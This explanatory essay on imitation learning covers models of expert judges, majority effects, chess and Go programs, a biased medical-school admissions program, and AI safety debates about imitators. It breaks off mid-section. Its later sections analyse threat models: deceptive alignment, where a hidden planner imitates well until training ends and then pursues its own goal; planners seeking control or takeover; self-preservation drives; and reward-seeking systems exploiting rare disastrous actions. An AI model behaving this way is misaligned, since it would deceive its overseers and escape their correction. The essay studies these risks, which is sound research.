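In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) reanalysed judgments that 29 clinical psychologists had made about 861 psychiatric patients. Without meeting the patients, the psychologists had rated each one from least to most psychotic, using only 11 scores from the patient's answers to a long personality questionnaire. Staff at seven hospitals and clinics had already diagnosed every patient as either psychotic or neurotic, so Goldberg could check the ratings against those diagnoses.

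He then built a model of each psychologist. It multiplied each of the 11 scores by a weight and added up the results, with the weights chosen to bring the total as close as possible to that psychologist's own ratings. The diagnoses played no part in this. Finally, he calculated how strongly the psychologists' ratings and the models' ratings correlated with the diagnoses:

| | Psychologists | Models |
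|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Typical | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Least accurate | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Average of all 29 psychologists' ratings | 0.35 | 0.33 |

Twenty-five of the 29 models did better than the psychologists they copied. The typical gain was small, and even the best possible weights, fitted to the diagnoses themselves, reached only 0.46. But when Goldberg fitted the models to about 86 patients and tested them on the other 775, the model still did better than the psychologist in 72% of comparisons.

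### Why a copy can beat the original

A psychologist who rates the same patient twice from the same scores may give two different ratings because of boredom, tiredness or distraction. These variations have nothing to do with the patient, so they can only make the ratings less accurate. A model always gives the same rating to the same scores.

A model also loses something, because a weighted sum can't represent every rule that an expert might use. Goldberg used an equation that separates the two effects. Slightly rearranged, it is

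$$r_{\text{judge}} = r_{\text{model}} \times R + n$$

Here $r_{\text{judge}}$ and $r_{\text{model}}$ are the correlations with the diagnoses, $R$ is the correlation between the psychologist's ratings and the model's, and $n$ is the accuracy that the psychologist gains from patterns the weighted sum misses. For the typical psychologist, $R$ was 0.77 and $n$ was about 0.05. This gives 0.31 × 0.77 + 0.05 = 0.29, close to the measured 0.28. The model therefore lost about 0.05 in correlation by missing those patterns, but gained about 0.07 by applying the weighted sum without deviation.

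Some of that straying was systematic. A psychologist might consistently apply a complicated but useless rule, and the model would leave that out too.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists removed most of the inconsistency without any model. $R$ rose to 0.89, and modelling the average didn't improve it. Goldberg concluded that pooling judges may generally work better than modelling one, but pooling requires every judge to rate every case.

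These psychologists and their models had the same information, but a triage nurse usually knows things that the record leaves out. A model of her might lose much more by missing that information than it gained by being consistent.

### What the experts contributed

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reviews several studies of this kind. In one of them, from 1971, Dawes studied psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon. An admissions committee had rated them when they applied, and in 1969 the faculty rated them on a scale from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). The committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the faculty's. A model of the committee, based on test scores, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each applicant's previous college, predicted the faculty's ratings better, with a correlation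 of 0.25.

The committee's figure rests on only 23 students. With so few, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.24 to 0.56, so this study alone is weak evidence that the model was better. But the other studies point the same way, and they include a comparison that changes how we should explain the result:

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
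|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by other Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Illinois students' grades, judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values that experimenters had assigned to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

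Dawes and his colleague Corrigan chose the size of each weight at random and fixed only its sign, so that higher grades always counted in an applicant's favour. The figures are averages over 10,000 such models, which did about as well as the models of the judges and sometimes better. Dawes had already drawn the conclusion in a talk called *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor*.

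The models' advantage therefore came from using the right measures, counting each in the right direction, and adding them up the same way every time. It didn't come from finding especially good weights behind the judges' inconsistent choices, because fairly different weights often produce similar rankings. For example, if $X$ and $Y$ are unrelated measures on the same scale, $2X + Y$ and $X + 2Y$ have a correlation of 0.80.

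Dawes describes a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease that separates the skill of spotting relevant features from the skill of combining them into a judgment. Expert doctors recorded the features of each patient's biopsy and then rated how severe the disease was overall. Their ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but the features they had recorded did, once a researcher fitted weights to the survival times.

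Dawes knew of one published exception. Forty-three bank loan officers used five financial ratios to judge which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. They were right 74% of the time on average, and models of them were right 72% of the time. Some of the ratios had a few extreme values, and when Goldberg rescaled the ratios and reanalysed the data, 72% of the models beat the officer they copied. So a model can be less accurate than the person it copies just because its developer didn't rescale the inputs.

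### Majorities

A model trained on several people can also remove mistakes that only some of them make. Suppose three nurses each choose the right patient 70% of the time, and their errors are independent. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784$$

The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, although no nurse does better than 70%. With five such nurses the figure is 83.7%, and with eleven it is 92.2%.

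An imitator can produce the same effect without a vote if it picks its most likely option instead of drawing at random. If 70% of the nurses in the record would call the woman with chest pain, the imitator always calls her, as a very large group of nurses would by majority vote.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied a simple setting where every expert is equally likely to have supplied each answer. They proved that a model must favour the more popular answers to score higher than the best expert. A model that draws at random from the experts' combined probabilities scores exactly their average, which can't be higher than the best expert's score.

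Developers control this with a setting called temperature, written $\tau$. The usual method raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1:

$$P_\tau(x) = \frac{P(x)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_y P(y)^{1/\tau}}$$

At $\tau = 1$ the probabilities don't change. With two patients, lowering $\tau$ to 0.5 raises a probability of 0.70 to 0.84, and a $\tau$ of 0.1 raises it to more than 0.999.

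### Chess models that outplay their teachers

Zhang and colleagues tested this with games from Lichess, a free chess site. They trained three language models, each with 50 million parameters, to predict the next move in a written record of a game. They trained the first only on games between players rated up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. None received the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings.

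Each model then played 300 games against Stockfish, a strong chess program, set to three levels. A model lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, which almost always selects the likeliest move, the first two models reached ratings of about 1500. Elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues put the first model's rating nearer 1450, still 450 points above the best player it had learned from. Under the standard Elo formula, a player with that lead should score about 93% against the weaker player. At a temperature of 1, neither model played better than the players it had learned from.

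Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the model's chance of winning, as estimated by Stockfish, by an average of 2.15 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 points in some. This fits how weak players lose, which is by playing reasonable moves for a while and then making a serious mistake. Different players make different mistakes, so in any one position, fewer players may choose a given bad move than the good one.

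The third model did not rise above 1500. Zhang and colleagues suggest that stronger players make less varied mistakes, so choosing the majority's move avoids fewer of them. In positions that occurred often enough to measure, the choices of players rated up to 1500 did vary less than those of the weaker groups. But most positions in the middle of a game occur only once, so the researchers could check this mainly for openings and endgames. The models' own limits may also explain the result. The first two models ended up at similar ratings despite learning from players of different strengths, as we might expect if a small model playing without a board can't get much beyond 1500.

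Zhang and colleagues' models made fewer mistakes than the players, but the experiment gives no evidence that the method finds moves human experts could not have thought of.

### Mistakes that people share

The majority calculation assumes that people err independently. Suppose the records cover many nurses at two clinics, and each nurse is right 70% of the time. At the first clinic, 70% of the nurses are right on every case. At the second, all of the nurses are right on 70% of the cases and all of them are wrong on the rest. An imitator that always takes the most likely option would be right every time at the first clinic but only 70% of the time at the second, even though the individual nurses are equally accurate at both.

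A majority vote can also be less accurate than the individual voters. If three nurses each have a 40% chance of being right about a deceptive case, their majority is right 35.2% of the time.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can be the most common even if most people are wrong, provided that they don't all choose the same wrong answer. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this with an invented world of fictional people and places. Each of 100 simulated experts knew only 20% of the facts and held random false beliefs about the rest. GPT-2, trained on what these experts wrote, answered more than 80% of questions correctly at low temperature. For any one fact, about 20 experts gave the right answer, while the other 80 were spread across different wrong answers.

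Real people often share their misconceptions, as Abreu and colleagues point out. But a model can still beat everyone it learned from if people mostly speak about what they know. Suppose one nurse makes the right call for 90% of children and 60% of adults, and another does the reverse. Each is right 75% of the time if half the patients are children. If each nurse makes 80% of the calls for the group she is better with, an imitator that draws at random from their choices is right 84% of the time:

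$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.84$$

If they split both groups evenly, the model is right 75% of the time. If each mostly handles the group she is worse with, its accuracy drops to 66%. Abreu and colleagues proved that with two experts, this advantage depends on each expert contributing more of the examples in the areas where that expert is better. In their invented world, a model became accurate even when each expert knew only a small fraction of the facts, as long as there were enough experts and they mostly wrote about their own areas.

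They also describe how a model could answer a question that none of its sources could. One person might know that a certain medicine contains a particular ingredient, and another that this ingredient is dangerous for people with kidney disease. A model that has learned both facts could work out that the medicine is dangerous for these patients. This goes further than choosing the majority answer, since no one in the record had given this one. But it only works if the facts are right and the model learns to combine them instead of memorising them separately.

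### St George's Hospital Medical School

An admissions program at St George's, a London medical school, copied a fault that its human assessors shared. In the 1970s, the school rejected about three-quarters of its applicants on their written applications alone. Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the assessors, wanted to automate this stage. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he studied how he and his colleagues made their choices and wrote a program to mimic them. He hoped to save time and remove inconsistencies between assessors, the same improvement that Goldberg had found in his models.

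*A blot on the profession* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), a *British Medical Journal* editorial republished by the AI Incident Database, describes what followed. Franglen adjusted the program until, by 1979, its gradings had a 90–95% correlation with the selection panel's. (IEEE Spectrum reports the same figures as the rate of agreement between the program and the panel.) By 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening.

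The application form didn't ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. A non-European name could cost an applicant 15 points, according to IEEE Spectrum, and women lost three points on average. In December 1986, two senior lecturers at the school, Dr Burke and Dr Collier, reported the program to the Commission for Racial Equality. The commission published its report on 25 February 1988 and found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. As many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their race or sex. A minister told the UK Parliament that the school accepted the finding and had revised its procedures. The school also offered places to three people it had turned down.

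Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program reflected a bias already in the system and did not introduce a new one. This matters for imitation because a fairer program would have agreed with the panel less often, so discriminating raised the program's score on the test that persuaded the school to trust it. At most 3% of applicants lost an interview this way, so a score of 90–95% did not reveal the problem.

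Making the choices more consistent can also make a shared bias worse. Suppose that 60% of assessors would reject an applicant because of her name, and the other 40% would interview her. With a human assessor, she has a 40% chance of an interview. An imitator that always picks the most likely choice would reject her every time, because the step that removed blunders from the chess models would also remove the fair decisions of the 40%.

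The panel's choices could not show whether these penalties were mistakes or what the assessors wanted, for the same reason that a nurse's choices can't. The commission judged the penalties by a law that applied regardless of what the assessors wanted. It could do this partly because the penalties were written in a program. Lowry and Macpherson note that St George's had a higher share of students with non-European names than most London medical schools (12%, compared with 5% at Westminster). Other schools may well have discriminated at least as much, but they had no program that anyone could inspect.

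### Matching players and beating them

Whether a model should improve on people depends on its purpose, and two well-known game programs had opposite purposes. Maia, which McIlroy-Young and colleagues presented in 2020, is a family of chess programs built to play as people do. Each version learned from players in a narrow band of ratings, such as 1100 to 1200 or 1900 to 2000. If most players at that level would fall into a trap, the version trained on them should too. This makes Maia useful for studying human mistakes or giving someone a realistic opponent. Results from Zhang and colleagues suggest that a version that always played the most likely move could be stronger than the players it was meant to resemble, and so imitate them less accurately.

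The company DeepMind built the program AlphaGo to win at the board game Go, but began by training a neural network to imitate human players. The network learned from about 30 million positions from games between strong players, until it could predict their next move 57% of the time. It then played against earlier versions of itself, and reinforcement learning made moves from games it won more likely and moves from games it lost less likely. The improved network beat the version trained only to imitate in more than 80% of games.

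DeepMind used these self-played games to train another network to estimate who would win from any position. The finished program, AlphaGo, combined this estimate with a search through possible continuations, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. In the second game it played a move that, according to DeepMind, its imitation network gave a human about a 1 in 10,000 chance of choosing. A program that always played the most likely human move would not have chosen it, but AlphaGo also judged moves by how likely they were to lead to a win.

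The finished program still used the original imitator of human choices to suggest which moves to search, because this worked better than using the stronger network, which had been trained to win. DeepMind attributed this to people considering a variety of promising moves, while the stronger network concentrated on one. Dawes similarly found that experts were better at knowing what information to look at than at combining it.

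DeepMind's later system AlphaZero learned chess by playing itself, without using human games. Zhang and colleagues describe it as far stronger than earlier champion programs such as Stockfish. A system that can measure success exactly and practise without limit may not need a record of human choices.

### When there is no score to learn from

AlphaGo's second stage worked because the rules of Go determine who won. The program could also try moves nobody had played and see the results, as many times as needed, without harming anyone. A waiting room offers neither advantage. The clinic can record which patients died only under the order in which the nurses called them. If the nurse calls the man, the record can't show what would have happened had he waited another hour.

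Decisions can also create the outcomes that seem to justify them. In Dawes's example, a waiter who expects a table to tip badly pays it less attention and gets a small tip. Similarly, an admissions officer who picks a promising student may take the student's later success as proof of good judgment, even though the university's teaching was partly responsible. St George's could follow the applicants it admitted but couldn't observe how those it rejected would have done there.

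Even the outcomes in the studies of judges were often other people's opinions. Goldberg's psychologists had to predict clinicians' diagnoses, and Dawes's committee had to predict faculty ratings. These diagnoses and ratings were worth predicting because they were better informed than the judges' predictions. But a model trained on them could pick up any prejudice that the clinicians or the faculty shared.

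Some goals have no usable measure. Dawes says that a graduate school would really like to predict something like a student's fulfilment in their profession, which nobody has defined well and which would take at least 20 years to observe. He suggests choosing measures that people believe are related to the goal and adding them with equal weights. This avoids copying the judges' inconsistency, but the result is only as good as the choice of measures, and there is no outcome to check that choice against.

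Denver chose a police bullet in this way in 1974, when its police wanted a new type and civil liberties groups objected. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve. The aims were to stop an attacker, avoid serious injury and avoid harm to bystanders. Hammond and Adelman then asked ballistics experts to rate each bullet on these aims. The policymakers couldn't agree on how much each aim mattered, so the researchers weighted them equally. They found a bullet that stopped people more effectively than the existing one and was less likely to injure them seriously, and the city council accepted it. The choice of weights may have mattered little, because only eight bullets were worth considering. Every other bullet was no better than one of these eight on either stopping power or harm, and worse on at least one of the two measures.

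A similar problem arises in teaching a model research judgment, a sense of which ideas deserve months of work. A developer could train the model on reviewers' scores for past proposals. Using the typical score for each proposal would remove the effect of one reviewer's bad mood, but not any enthusiasm that reviewers shared for a fashionable topic. A model trained on the results of experiments could learn things the reviewers didn't know, but those results exist only for ideas that somebody thought worth trying, and a successful experiment can be unimportant. Citations are a closer measure of importance, but they also reflect fashion, and projects that reviewers chose to fund are more likely to be cited.

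A laboratory could test such a model by funding a few ideas that the model rates highly and reviewers rate poorly, along with a few that only the reviewers like. This would do for research what trying new moves did for AlphaGo. But each attempt would take months instead of seconds, and someone would still have to decide which results were important.

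## Judging whether an accurate imitator would be safe

AlphaGo won a game with a move that people would almost never have chosen, because its training rewarded winning. That is harmless in Go, but a scheduling program that found an equally surprising way to shorten a clinic's average wait might do it by turning patients away at the door. Training a program to imitate the nurses would not favor doing that, since no nurse in the record ever did. The program's failure to go beyond what people do therefore seems to make it safer.

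### Why imitation looks cautious

Some researchers fear that a very capable AI system could take control of the world and cause human extinction. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) reject six arguments that an advanced imitator would pose this risk. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people would accept human extinction if they had such control. An imitator that took control and let humanity go extinct would therefore be a very poor copy of a person, and an advanced imitator should be a good one. Cohen and Hutter do think that long-term planning systems are dangerous, because developers train them to be as competent as possible rather than as human-like as possible.

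Christiano had made a related argument in an essay on Arbital, a website that explains ideas in AI alignment. He considers systems that choose each action by what their user would do, approve of or want at that moment. Such a system needs only a vague understanding of people to predict that users won't approve of being killed. A system that somewhat misunderstood its user would still ask questions and avoid manipulation, so the user could correct it. But such a system has only as much foresight as its user.

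Both arguments depend on how people behave, but no record shows what an ordinary person would do with unlimited power. A commenter on the forum post *Just Imitate Humans?* worries that people, and therefore imitations of them, may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances.

### Acting on predicted approval

Christiano's approval-directed agent predicts how highly a person would rate each possible action after long consideration, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. This agent can do things that an imitator of a nurse would not, because she can recognise a good way to clear a long queue even if she wouldn't have thought of it. It also differs from a scheduler that pursues short waits, because she rates the action itself. If she can see that a plan involves turning patients away, she would give it a low rating, however short the waits would be.

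The rating scale can change which patient the agent calls. Suppose that calling the man with abdominal pain is the better choice in 95% of cases like this one, but in the other 5% the woman with chest pain dies waiting. If the nurse rates the better call 1 and the other call 0, the agent expects a rating of 0.95 for calling the man and 0.05 for calling the woman, so it calls the man. If she rates a fatal call −100, the expected rating for calling the man falls to 0.95 − 5 = −4.05, and the agent calls the woman.

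Ryan Carey points out in a comment on Christiano's essay that an agent searching for the highest predicted rating also finds actions that the prediction overrates, as happens when systems train on a reward model. He accepts that actions close to what people do may be good enough if a system samples from human behaviour, but thinks an optimising system could still lead to catastrophe.

In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano suggests that approval suits weak systems, which are unlikely to fool the user, and imitation suits systems powerful enough to copy the user well. Real systems may be strong in some ways and weak in others, so a system might be able to manipulate its user but not imitate them.

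### When the closest copy always fails

Christiano explains his doubts about pure mimicry in Arbital's *Against mimicry*. A "copycat" is attractive because it never does anything the user wouldn't do. But a machine often can't do exactly what a person does, and then its closest imitation may be useless.

In his example, a person stacks blocks in about three seconds and succeeds 95% of the time. In the other 5% of attempts, the pile collapses. A robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over just as a person does. The robot tries to stay close to the person's behavior, as measured by KL divergence. If it always fails, the divergence is ln(1/0.05), or about 3.0. If it ever succeeds, the divergence is infinite, because the person never stacks the blocks that slowly. The best imitation by this measure is therefore to fail every time.

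Everybody wants slow success, but it never appears in the record. The clinic's imitator mostly avoids this problem because it can call any patient the nurse can.

Christiano thinks it is sensible to fall back on maximisation, for instance by maximising a person's rating of how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour. He also proposes that the person adapt to what the machine can do. Both perform the task, and an evaluator guesses which of them produced each result. Each tries to pass as the other, but the person must still succeed at the task. In the example, the person would learn to stack slowly so that the robot can copy them.

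This works only if the person and the machine share some way of doing the task. If the person can only walk and the machine can only crawl, the machine learns nothing from the person about getting across the room. The evaluator must also be able to recognise success, and the person needs to understand the evaluator well enough to know what would fool it.

### Learning to plan in order to predict

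The main argument against imitation is that a good model of a planner may have to plan. David Krueger set it out in the 2019 post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*:

1. People's decisions come partly from planning, so a flexible model that imitates them well should learn something close to that planning process.
2. It probably won't learn exactly the right process.
3. The result may be a planner with different aims, and such a planner is likely to seek resources and control as a means to those aims.

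Krueger gives the example of a person who plans only a limited time ahead. A model imitating this person might learn to plan ahead without learning the limit. He is quite uncertain how much this matters, and notes that the errors may be harmless or that developers could restrict training to models that can't plan.

Suppose a nurse plans only to the end of her eight-hour shift. By spending ten hours lobbying, she could win control of the hospital's beds and save patients an hour of waiting for every hour she worked afterwards. She doesn't do it, because the lobbying would take longer than her shift. A planner with the same aims but no time limit would start lobbying at once.

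Cohen and Hutter deny that a model would learn the second planner. As they present the argument that it would, the model finds that the simplest description of some human actions is "whatever best achieves the goal", and then acts on that description. They reply that no human action has ever been optimal in this extreme sense. People who agonise over a paper for hours still don't take over the world to make sure it's good. They also argue that a model wouldn't apply such a rule in only a few contexts, because a rule that describes people as acting like humans in most situations and optimally in others is needlessly complicated.

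This reply works if the record contains chances to lobby that the nurse passed up, since the planner without a limit would predict those choices badly. If the record shows only which patients the nurse called from the waiting room, both planners may predict it equally well. An imitator that can only call patients couldn't lobby, so the danger comes when a developer gives it email or a budget, neither of which the record covers.

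Christiano had a similar disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk. According to Christiano's account on Arbital, Yudkowsky thought a model might learn that people maximise some measure of value, get the measure slightly wrong, and kill its users because that scored highest. Christiano answered that this would be a comically bad prediction of what a person would do. He thought they disagreed about how hard it is for a model that isn't human to detect this error.

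### A planner that directs attention

An older argument, from Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Dreams of Friendliness*, applies even when the model isn't copying anyone's planning. In Cohen and Hutter's restatement, very accurate prediction requires decisions about what to pay attention to, and some part of the model makes those decisions with the aim of predicting accurately. Most aims are easier to achieve with complete control over humanity, so, according to the argument, this part of the model will notice that and try to take control.

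Cohen and Hutter object to the word "most", because predicting the next action is a short-term aim. They mainly dispute the claim that the planner would notice the opportunity. All its past choices affected only a calculation inside a computer. The hypothesis that its choices have no other effects fits everything it has observed, and is simpler than the hypothesis that they also affect events outside the computer.

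The obvious objection is that a model that predicts people must know a great deal about the world, including the computer that runs it. Cohen and Hutter reply that the planner would also have to learn to represent what would happen outside the computer if it chose differently. It is hard to say how much extra learning this requires, but it may be little for a language model whose training text describes how such models work and what people do with their answers.

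### A planner that waits

A 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues described a problem they call deceptive alignment. Their examples concerned reinforcement learning, and they claimed only that the problem might occur. Cohen and Hutter adapt the idea to imitation. In their version, the network contains a planner that has its own goal and correctly believes that training will change it if it predicts people badly. The planner therefore imitates people well until training ends and then pursues its goal.

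Cohen and Hutter deny two of the premises. They doubt that the planner would come to believe it exists in a world that continues after the next training step, because predicting the next human action doesn't require that belief. They also deny that good behaviour would protect the planner from change. During training, the planner's only useful contribution is to approve the output of whatever part of the network simulates a person. A fixed "yes" would work as well, so training should replace the planner or put it to better use. They concede that this second reply isn't conclusive, because it depends on how future networks are built.

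They answer the remaining three arguments more briefly:

| Argument | Premise that Cohen and Hutter deny | Their reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model that can simulate human planning contains a planner, which will seek control (Yudkowsky, 2023) | The planner carries out its plans | Working out which emails to send doesn't send them |
| A model decides that it is a character in a story about an AI takeover and continues the story (Branwen, 2022) | The model would adopt this belief by default, and continuing the story would be dangerous | The data came from people on Earth, and human authors don't know how to take over the world |
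| A model suspects that intelligent beings elsewhere are broadcasting its data, and copies the "mistakes" they insert to gain influence (Christiano, 2016) | This suspicion is simple enough to take seriously | An explanation without the beings fits the same data and is simpler |

### Predicting many people

Imitators that start from a language model raise a further doubt, because such a model may learn to predict people without becoming like them. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine an actress who learns to predict each drunk in a bar individually. She doesn't get drunk herself, and if she did, she would predict worse because she might confuse one drunk with another. Similarly, they argue, a model that predicts millions of different writers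 needs abilities that none of those writers has, and doesn't need to become like any of them.

They also explain why people find this hard to believe. A person can predict an angry friend by getting a little angry and noticing what she wants to do, because the two have similar brains. A language model starts with nothing like a human brain, so it can't use that shortcut. On this view, a model that produces kind words is performing, and the words don't show what it would do for reasons of its own.

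A model can imitate a person accurately without working like one inside. This doesn't refute Cohen and Hutter, whose argument requires only that the model's actions resemble a person's, because a model that acts as a person would causes no more trouble than the person. But it removes one reason to trust an imitator in unfamiliar situations. A model that worked like a nurse inside would probably keep acting like one when something unexpected happened. A language model fine-tuned on one nurse's choices has also learned to predict liars and fictional villains, so an odd enough situation might lead it to predict someone other than the nurse.

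In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues have nearly the opposite worry, that imitating human writing plausibly leads a model to imitate human drives such as self-preservation. Those drives could be dangerous in a system with superhuman abilities. They propose training a model that predicts what people would do but has no stake in the result, and keeping any decision-making in separate code that people can inspect. Cohen is a co-author, so he evidently doesn't think his case for imitation settles how to build safe systems.

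### What would count as evidence

Bengio and colleagues cite growing evidence of deception and self-preservation in language models. This evidence doesn't directly test whether an accurate imitator would be safe, because leading language models aren't pure imitators. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, describe them as reinforcement learning systems that a penalty keeps close to a purely predictive model. Bad behaviour could come from the predictive model or from the reinforcement learning. Running the same tests on a model before and after reinforcement learning would help to show which.

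Even then, a pure imitator that resisted shutdown might be copying people accurately, since people resist being killed. An imitator that sought control more often than the people it had learned from, given the same opportunity, would be evidence for Krueger's argument. To test this, researchers could record people who had an easy chance to gain influence over a project and mostly declined it, then give an imitator the same chance in independent runs.

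A planner that behaves well until training ends would pass this test too. Researchers could test whether training removes such a planner by deliberately putting one into a network and then continuing to train the network only to imitate people. If the planner survived, Cohen and Hutter's second reply to deceptive alignment would be much weaker. If it disappeared every time, that would be good evidence for the reply, at least in networks of that design.

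Their claims about simplicity are harder to test. They depend on one description of the world being simpler than another for a machine, and nobody has a measure of simplicity known to match what a large neural network learns.

Keeping a reward-seeking system close to an imitator is also less safe than using the imitator alone. A careful statistical model gives some small probability to almost everything a person might do. Suppose it gives a disastrous action a probability of one in a million. Making that action certain adds ln 1,000,000, or about 13.8, to the system's KL divergence from the imitator. If a developer allows an average of 0.1 per decision, the total allowed over 1,000 decisions is 100, which is enough for the system to take the disastrous action seven times. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* makes this point about a full Bayesian imitator, which weighs every possible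 model of the person. The system can exploit strange possibilities that the imitator is too uncertain to rule out.

### Rare errors with large costs

A small error can matter a great deal even if the imitator contains no hidden planner. Errors compound as the imitator acts. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) also argue in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* that the seriousness of a one-percentage-point error depends on how likely the event was when people were choosing, which most measures of accuracy ignore. An increase from 1% to 2% is usually tolerable, since people already live with the 1%, but if an event goes from one in a billion to 1%, it may be one that people had very good reasons to avoid.

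Earlier theory also assumed that the imitator could start again after a failure, which is impossible when, for example, it makes decisions about a hospital patient's treatment. Cohen and colleagues therefore designed an imitator that never needs a restart and, when unsure, asks the person to decide.

The imitator keeps many models of the person and updates the weight of each according to how well it predicted the person's choices. It takes a model seriously if its weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and all the better ones. For each option, it then uses the lowest probability that any of these models gives. Suppose it takes three models of a nurse seriously:

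| | Calls the woman | Calls the man |
|---|---|---|
| Model A (correct) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Model B | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Model C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lowest | 0.5 | 0.3 |

The lowest values add up to 0.8, so the imitator calls the woman with probability 0.5, calls the man with probability 0.3, and asks the nurse the remaining 0.2 of the time. If the three models assigned the same probabilities, the imitator would never ask. If any model assigned an option zero probability, the imitator would never take that option on its own.

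As long as the correct model is among those it takes seriously, the imitator is never more likely to choose an option on its own than the nurse would be. Counting the times it asks her, the probability that any option is chosen is at most 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 times hers. Over ten decisions, this factor compounds to at most 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2. A disaster that had a one-in-a-billion chance with the nurse in charge would then have at most about a six-in-a-billion chance.

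Over thousands of decisions this factor would become enormous, so the imitator has to ask less often as it learns. Cohen and colleagues proved that it does. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at decision $t$, then

$$\text{expected value of } \sum_t \theta_t^3 \le \frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right)$$

where $|A|$ is the number of options and $w$ is the weight that the correct model had at the start. The sum is finite, so the imitator can't go on asking at a fixed rate for ever. The probability that it ever stops taking the correct model seriously is at most $\alpha/w$.

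These guarantees are numerically very weak. With two options, $w = 0.001$ and $\alpha = 0.00001$, the correct model drops out at most 1% of the time. But the limit on the sum is about 4.8 × 10¹⁹, which would let the imitator ask the nurse about one decision in ten for longer than any hospital will exist. The general bound on rare disasters uses the same quantity. With these values, it is useful only for events that the nurse would cause with a probability below $10^{-1{,}500{,}000}$.

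An imitator did much better in a simulation where it learned to choose restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency. It started with about half a million possible models of the employee who normally chose. A client would leave once the recommendations clearly didn't match the mix that client wanted. In 20 runs of 32,768 time steps each, no client left, and the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run on average. Clients needed a recommendation in about three-eighths of the steps, so it asked for help in about 4% of those steps.

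The correct model was among the half million, which is the assumption least likely to hold for a real person. Cohen and colleagues admit that there will always be some mismatch. They also need a good $\alpha$, which requires estimating $w$, and they can't offer general advice on how to do that.

Another assumption is that an action has the same effect whoever chooses it. The clinic's missing vital signs would make this false. If the nurse often calls the woman because her pulse looks alarming, the woman is already in more danger when the nurse calls her than when the imitator does, so the same call would have different results.

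The full method also needs too much computation to run on any real computer with a broad set of models. Practical versions compare a handful of imitators and consult the person when the imitators disagree. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2019 experiment by Menda and colleagues in which this approach made an imitator more robust, though in an environment that could be restarted. None of these methods protects against mistakes made by the person being imitated.

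### Combining short judgments

An imitator of a person who thinks for ten minutes can't answer a question that takes a week. Christiano's proposal is to build long deliberations out of short ones. *Imitation-based agent*, an encyclopedia entry by Yudkowsky, describes plain imitation as the starting point for larger schemes in which AI systems repeatedly imitate a person working with AI systems. Researchers call one such scheme iterated amplification:

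1. Train an imitator on a person's answers to short questions.
2. Let the person answer harder questions with help from several copies of the imitator.
3. Train a new imitator on those answers, and repeat.

Suppose a laboratory must decide which of two research proposals to fund. Someone there divides the decision into five questions, such as whether the method could work and whether anyone has tried it. Copies of the imitator divide each question into five more, and further copies divide each of those into five. That makes 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 short judgments. At ten minutes each, they would take a person 26 hours, although the imitator might produce them in minutes. Each judgment is something a person might have said, and anyone can read it.

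Even a low error rate can ruin the result. If a decision depends on about 155 judgments, each is right 99% of the time, errors are independent and any error spoils the answer, the decision is sound only 21% of the time. Asking each question several times would remove many of these errors, but not those that the person makes consistently.

A more basic objection is that some judgments can't be divided among helpers. A senior researcher may find a proposal dull because of thousands of papers she has read, and be unable to say which ones. Nobody can split that impression among 156 helpers who have ten minutes each. The parts of a judgment can also depend on each other. A weakness in the method may be fatal for one aim and harmless for another, so somebody has to see the method and the aim together to know to ask whether the weakness matters. Checking a long proof is easier to divide, because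 each step depends only on earlier steps that a helper can read.

A laboratory could test this before training any model. It could give each of 156 people a ten-minute piece of the work, then compare their combined answer with the answer of a researcher who had spent a week on both proposals. If the people did badly, accurate imitations of them would do badly too.

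## Deciding when people can stop choosing

The clinic doesn't have to hand over every decision at once. If its model predicts the nurses' decisions well for most patients but badly for a few, the model can decide for most patients and leave the rest to a nurse. Researchers call this deferral. Before the model makes any decisions, the clinic needs evidence showing which ones it predicts accurately enough.

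### Handing over in stages

A cautious hand-over could go like this:

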